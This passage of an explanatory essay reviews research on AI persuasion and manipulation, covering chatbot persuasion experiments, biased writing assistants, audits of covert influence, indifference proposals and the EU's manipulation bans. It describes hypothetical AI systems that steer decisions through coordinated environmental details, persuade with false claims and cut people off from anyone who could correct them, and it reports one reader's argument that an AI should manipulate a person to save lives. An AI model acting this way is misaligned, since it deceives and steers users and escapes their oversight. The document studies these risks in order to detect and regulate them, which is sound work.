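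The models' advantage came largely from speed. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the models write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, the models lost their lead over debaters who had since practised against an AI. The slower models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. People were very bad at noticing which claims were false, and false claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones.

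### From opinions to actions

People can agree with a chatbot without acting on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to another website and enter their name and email address. Compared with a neutral chat, a persuasive conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

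Facts changed opinions most but were the least effective of eight conversation strategies for getting signatures, though they still added 16 points. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. Much of the conversations' influence therefore came from getting people to act on a view they already held, which is also when nudges seem to work best.

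The comparison with human experts included a test with real money. Participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

### Suggestions while writing

A writing assistant falls somewhere between conversation and surroundings. It suggests how the user might continue her sentence, but it doesn't address her or argue with her, and she can ignore the suggestions.

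In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) had people write about social issues with an AI assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Across two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, users' opinions moved towards the assistant's position. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that the shift was about half a point on a five-point scale and occurred even when people did not accept the suggested text. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, the suggestions had a stronger effect than ready-made arguments, and warning people about the bias did not prevent the shift.

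The researchers attribute the shift in opinion to users writing the biased views themselves, since expressing a view can change what a person believes. That can't be the whole explanation if opinions also shift among people who reject the suggestions. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that topics raised by an assistant's suggestions were more likely to appear in the finished essay, even after accounting for text the writer had accepted directly. The suggestions apparently also changed what people thought about as they wrote.

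This is the best evidence that a few words on a screen can change someone's opinion without an open attempt to persuade her. But the words concern the question she is writing about. A suggestion that innocent people have been executed is a reason to oppose the death penalty, unlike a word about old age, which gives nobody a reason to walk slowly.

### How the effects compare

Some of these experiments measured the share of people who made a particular choice, so their results can go on the same scale as those for trivial details and nudges:

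| Influence | Choice | Compared with | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priming, in independent replications | Various | No prime | About 0.1, converted from d = 0.002 |
| Letters and reminders from nudge units | Various | Usual practice | 1.4 |
| First place in a list of search results | A sponsored book | Chance | 2.4, not clearly above zero |
| First place on a ballot without party labels | A candidate | Other positions | About 3 |
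| A chatbot arguing for a petition | Signing it | A neutral chat | 12.8 and 19.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro arguing about a policy | Changing sides | One-sided cards | 14 to 18 |
| A chatbot promoting a book | A sponsored book | The same position, described neutrally | 34 |

Conversation had much larger effects than any of the trivial details. The book and petition experiments were also large and preregistered, so publication bias is less likely to explain their results than it is to explain the older results for nudges and primes.

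The political experiments that used a 100-point scale don't fit in this table. An average shift of 13 points could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a lot, and it doesn't show how many changed sides. If opinions had a standard deviation of 30 points, a shift of 13 would be d = 0.43, the same as the uncorrected average for nudges. The half-point shift caused by the writing assistants is an eighth of the range of a five-point scale, which is close to 13 points out of 100, but the two scales may not be equivalent.

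The table also compares people with very different amounts of exposure. Many people probably never read the nudge units' letters, while researchers paid participants to spend several minutes with a chatbot. Suppose only one person in 20 would discuss a petition with a chatbot for seven minutes. An effect of 19.7 points on those people would add about one point across the whole population, less than the average letter adds. Low participation matters a lot to a political campaign but much less to an AI that people already talk to every day.

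### Why talking works better

A controller can tell which decision an argument favours, but not which decision a trivial detail, such as serving someone porridge, will favour. An argument for reporting an alarm may fail or occasionally backfire, but it clearly favours reporting.

A person can also tell an AI what is holding her back. If she doubts that a flat is quiet, the AI can talk about the thick walls, and if her reply shows that her real worry is the rent, it can change the subject. A smell or a background colour can't respond to an objection. A chatbot can also ask a person about her habits, whereas the AI that steered players in the game with two squares had to work out theirs from dozens of choices.

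Adapting to a person's replies probably accounts for less than half of a conversation's persuasive effect. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a fixed 200-word message had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. The conversations also contained more information than the message, so adapting does not explain all of the remaining third. Most of the influence came from the reasons given. An AI could therefore have much of the same influence by choosing which pages to display, if the person read them.

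False reasons can work as well as true ones if the person can't check them. Telling Petrov that radar had confirmed the missiles would have removed one of his reasons for doubt. But he could ask the radar operators, so the lie would have worked only if it also came from them. Controlling someone's surroundings would help an AI most by cutting that person off from anyone who could correct what it said.

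### Reasons for doubt

The effects of these conversations fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in their 2026 experiments again after five to ten months, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Repeated conversations might sustain or strengthen an effect, but these experiments did not test that. Fading also matters less if the person decides straight away, as Petrov had to.

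Most participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to talk to a stranger or a machine. Some may have changed their answers to please the researchers, but a small effect lasted for months, which suggests that this doesn't explain the whole effect. In the 2025 political experiments, participants stayed for seven turns on average, though they could leave after two and still be paid. Outside a study, they would also hear from friends, newspapers and the other side.

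The larger problem is that participants had almost nothing at stake. They chose between invented funds, signed petitions or gave away part of a pound. In DeepMind's own summary, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) cautions that behaviour in these studies does not necessarily predict what people do in the real world. Ethics committees would rightly stop researchers from trying to talk people into ruinous investments or harmful treatments, so good experimental evidence on such decisions will remain scarce. People facing such decisions usually have more reason to check what they hear, and often know more about the subject. Knowledge of the candidates sharply reduced the effect of biased search results, and knowledge of the subject may limit a chatbot's influence too.

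## Could such influence be detected or forbidden?

People steered by an AI usually can't tell, because they don't know what they would have chosen otherwise. Comparing large groups can reveal an effect that can't be seen in any one person. By the earlier calculation, about 78,000 decisions are enough to detect a difference of one percentage point. A company with millions of users can easily collect that many, but outsiders usually can't.

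### What an auditor would need

Comparing people who got one version of a detail with people who got another can miss the influence completely. In the earlier example of 100 officers, as many could report an alarm after eggs as after porridge, even though an AI that knew how breakfast affected each officer could steer ten of them. To detect this influence, an auditor would have to compare officers whose breakfast the AI chose with officers whose breakfast was chosen at random.

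To detect such influence, an auditor would need a log of each setting the AI chose, the alternatives it had, the probability of each option, and what the person then decided. The auditor would also need a control group for whom the system set the details at random. Records of the AI's ordinary choices would not be enough, because if it tends to serve porridge to cautious men, porridge will appear to make men cautious even if it has no effect.

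With a control group, a coordinated programme would be much easier to detect than any of its parts. In an earlier illustration, an AI that had learned how to set 100 details raised a 50% chance to about 68%. About 230 decisions, half of them from the control group, would be enough to reveal an effect that large.

Outsiders seldom get this kind of access. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that almost all popular platforms keep their recommendation systems secret, partly to stop people from gaming them. Twitter published some of its algorithm but not the model weights, the learned numbers that an audit for manipulation would need most. Companies also have little reason to help with a study that might damage their reputation.

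Even an auditor with full access to a system has to decide what to compare it with. For a social media feed, that could be random posts, the newest posts first, a competitor's feed or no feed at all. Each comparison may give a different answer, and none is obviously the right one.

### An assistant that ignores its own influence

Finding an influence doesn't settle whether it was wrong. Armstrong's butler has to serve Petrov something, so it could not obey a rule against influencing him. In *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will*, Armstrong also rejects keeping the butler ignorant. He argues that serving eggs does not become manipulation just because the AI learns how the eggs will affect Petrov, and that it would be foolish to restrict what an AI knows. He instead proposes a form of indifference, in which the AI would know how its actions affect people's decisions but give those effects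 no weight when choosing what to do.

Armstrong leaves the exact definition open, but a small calculation illustrates the idea. Suppose Petrov's enjoyment of breakfast is worth 6 points with eggs and 5 with porridge. The AI values his silence at 1,000 points, and eggs lower the chance of silence by one percentage point. An ordinary AI subtracts 10 points from the score for eggs and serves porridge. An indifferent AI compares only the 6 and the 5, so it serves eggs.

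Carroll and colleagues describe one way to build such a system. Its designers could have it choose actions using a deliberately false model of cause and effect, in which its outputs don't change certain things about the user, such as beliefs or moods.

An AI indifferent to what a person decides would still influence the decision through details such as breakfast, but it would not aim many details at that decision. If it chose 100 details for unrelated reasons, their effects would mostly cancel out, but they might not if it chose them all for the same reason. For example, an AI that made a home as comfortable as possible might make the owner less willing to go out, without aiming at that result.

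The proposal is also troubling because, in this calculation, the indifferent AI knowingly raises the risk of nuclear war for a slightly nicer breakfast. One reader of the essay argued that knowledge does bring responsibility, as it would for someone who gave a child a lethal weapon that looked like a water pistol. Another thought the AI should manipulate Petrov if that would save lives, and noted that people hire therapists and teachers to influence them for the better. Armstrong agreed about saving the world, but replied that some people, including him, value some freedom from manipulation, and that some plans for keeping AI open to correction depend on that freedom.

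In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects that indifference would make an AI bad at giving advice. He argues that an AI can't successfully explain a new and unintuitive idea unless it cares whether the listener understands it. What people believe also affects what they want, so an AI that cares about their beliefs can't be wholly indifferent to what they want.

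This is a serious problem for a chatbot but not for a butler, which can cook well without caring what Petrov decides. Indifference would therefore be easier to apply to incidental details, which seem to have the least leverage, than to conversation, which has much more.

### Disclosure and the blue shoes

Another reader suggested that the butler could take its influence into account by telling Petrov what it knew about breakfast, so he could resist the effect if he wanted. The reader accepted that there is a limit to how much an AI much more intelligent than Petrov could explain to him.

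Disclosure may not weaken the influence much, judging by the earlier evidence on nudges and biased writing assistants. An AI that controlled 100 details would have to explain the effect of each one, and few people would read the list. But disclosure would at least let people object or switch the system off.

A different proposal is to check whether the outcome still depends on what the person wants. If a woman asks an AI to help her choose shoes, and she would end up with blue ones whatever her tastes had been, the AI is probably manipulating her. An auditor could test a shopping assistant this way without seeing inside it, by posing as customers with different tastes and checking whether they all end up with the same product.

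This test detects strong steering but not weak steering. Suppose 95% of people who want blue shoes buy blue shoes, as do 5% of people who want red ones. If a nudge raises these figures to 96% and 6%, purchases still depend almost entirely on taste, so the test misses the nudge. The test also fails if the AI first changes what the woman wants, because her purchase will then match her new taste.

The test can also give false alarms. One reader noted that a shop might truthfully say it had only blue shoes in stock. Another objected that the test requires people to imagine what they would have chosen with other preferences, an ability that an AI could manipulate. The reader who proposed the test replied that it was a useful way of thinking about manipulation, not a watertight definition.

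### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues identify four features that definitions of manipulation draw on and explain why each is hard to measure, but they don't settle on one definition.

An AI has an incentive to influence people if doing so would increase its reward in training. For example, a butler that earned reward whenever Petrov stayed silent would have an incentive to influence him. An auditor can look for such incentives by diagramming the training process and checking whether any path leads from the AI's actions to its reward through a person's beliefs or behaviour. But a system may never learn to act on an incentive, and one trained on human writing may imitate manipulation without being rewarded for it.

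Intent, in this sense, means that the AI acts as if it were planning to produce an effect, whether or not it has a mind. One possible test is to change what its actions lead to and see whether it adapts. If eggs began to keep Petrov silent and the butler switched from porridge to eggs, it was probably choosing breakfast for its effect on him. An AI with Armstrong's indifference would keep serving porridge.

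Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how an AI is trying to influence them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives nagging and peer pressure as counterexamples, since people commonly call these manipulation even though they are obvious. Asking people what they noticed is also an unreliable way to measure covertness, because they may misunderstand the system or take a hint from the question.

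On one definition, an influence is harmful if the person would have been better off without it. Applying this definition again requires a baseline, and also a judgment about which changes are bad. A program that chooses maths exercises, for example, is supposed to change what pupils believe. The butler that serves porridge to prevent a war and one that serves eggs to start a war both have an incentive, act with intent and work covertly, so they differ only in whether they do harm.

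### What the EU's AI Act prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since 2 February 2025. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published that same month, divide the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

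1. Somebody puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to decide differently.
4. The resulting behaviour causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

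Mougenot, Deterding and You note that the original draft of the EU AI Act mentioned only subliminal techniques, a term critics considered too narrow. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that manipulative and deceptive techniques were added after amendments from the European Parliament. The Commission's examples now include background sounds or images that alter a person's mood, so the ban could cover music and lighting in a home. It also covers systems that learn to manipulate without anyone intending it. But if the manipulation is incidental, a provider that took suitable precautions is not liable.

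Material distortion is harder to establish. The Commission interprets it as a substantial effect on behaviour. To make an informed decision, a person must understand the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI might affect what she does. Regulators usually consider the average member of the system's target group, but they can consider a particular person if the manipulation is highly personalised. They only have to show that a distortion is likely, not that it has already happened.

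The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Its significance depends on how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Small harms can together be significant, since *Recital 29*, an explanatory passage of the Act, refers to harms that build up over time. The ban does not cover ordinary lawful advertising or a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking.

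In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) recommended that the Act protect people's preferences as well as their behaviour, because each affects the other. The guidelines partly do this by including effects on opinions and beliefs in their account of impaired decisions.

### One song and a hundred details

Suppose that a company's home assistant earns a commission on an expensive loan, which a man is as likely as not to take. In one version, the assistant plays a song that raises the chance to 51%. In the other, it coordinates 100 details and raises the chance to 68%, which is possible only on optimistic assumptions. The conditions would probably apply as follows:

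| Condition | One song | 100 coordinated details |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody supplies or uses the AI | Yes | Yes |
| A banned type of technique | Arguably, if the AI chose the song to alter his mood | Probably, since the ban also covers combinations of techniques |
| Material distortion | Probably not, because the influence is minor | Arguably, if he doesn't know what the AI is doing |
| Significant harm | Only if the loan does him serious damage | Only if the loan does him serious damage |

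Neither version would let an individual borrower show that the AI had probably changed his decision. Out of 100 such men, 51 take the loan after hearing the song, and 50 of them would have taken it anyway, assuming the song puts nobody off. The song made the difference for about 2% of the borrowers. The coordinated details made the difference for 18 of the 68 borrowers, or about 26%.

A regulator needs to show only a plausible causal link between the techniques, the distortion and the harm, but even that would probably require comparing groups. The Commission notes that a system's opacity may affect the conclusion about causation, but does not say which side this would favour.

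The song could still do more damage in total. If the company played it to a million men in the same position, 10,000 more of them would take the loan. Regulators can count victims when they assess the harm, but a minor influence on each decision doesn't become substantial because the audience is large. The Commission also wants a narrow reading of the ban because the fines are high. A company could therefore cause harm legally by slightly influencing many people's decisions.

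The Act also has an exclusion for national security, so it would probably not protect an officer at a missile-warning base from his butler.

### Enforcement and the proposed Digital Fairness Act

National market surveillance authorities enforce the ban, on their own initiative or after a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a violation. According to *EU AI Act prohibited practices*, an unofficial guide, an amendment added two bans to Article 5 from 2 December 2026, one on sexual images made without consent and one on child sexual abuse material. The conditions for manipulation appear unchanged.

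Consumer law is more likely to forbid a single small nudge. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive does not require significant harm, and a misleading or aggressive practice can violate it just by being likely to change an average consumer's decision. But the directive covers only commercial practices, so it would not stop an AI from steering somebody's vote.

On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed to replace this directive with a Digital Fairness Act. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the act would apply directly in every member state and add nearly twenty obligations. As of mid-November, neither the Parliament nor the Council had taken a position on the proposal.

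The act would ban dark patterns, such as false claims that a product has almost sold out. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) reports that fines for cross-border abuses could reach 6% of global turnover. A leaked draft blacklisted ten design "traps", according to Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026).

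The Commission estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion a year in harm to consumers, including the value of their lost time. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) welcomes much of the proposal but argues that it still leaves users to do too much to protect themselves.

Banning particular designs makes sense because dark patterns had large effects in the experiment described earlier, and an inspector can find many of them just by trying to cancel a subscription. A similar blacklist of songs or smells would require knowing which ones affect decisions.

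A blacklist would also be of limited use against an AI that influences a woman by choosing which two flats to show her, since each page it displays could be honest. The proposal covers AI agents that act on people's behalf, but Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, consider it an open question whether the proposal would protect consumers adequately when such agents are involved.
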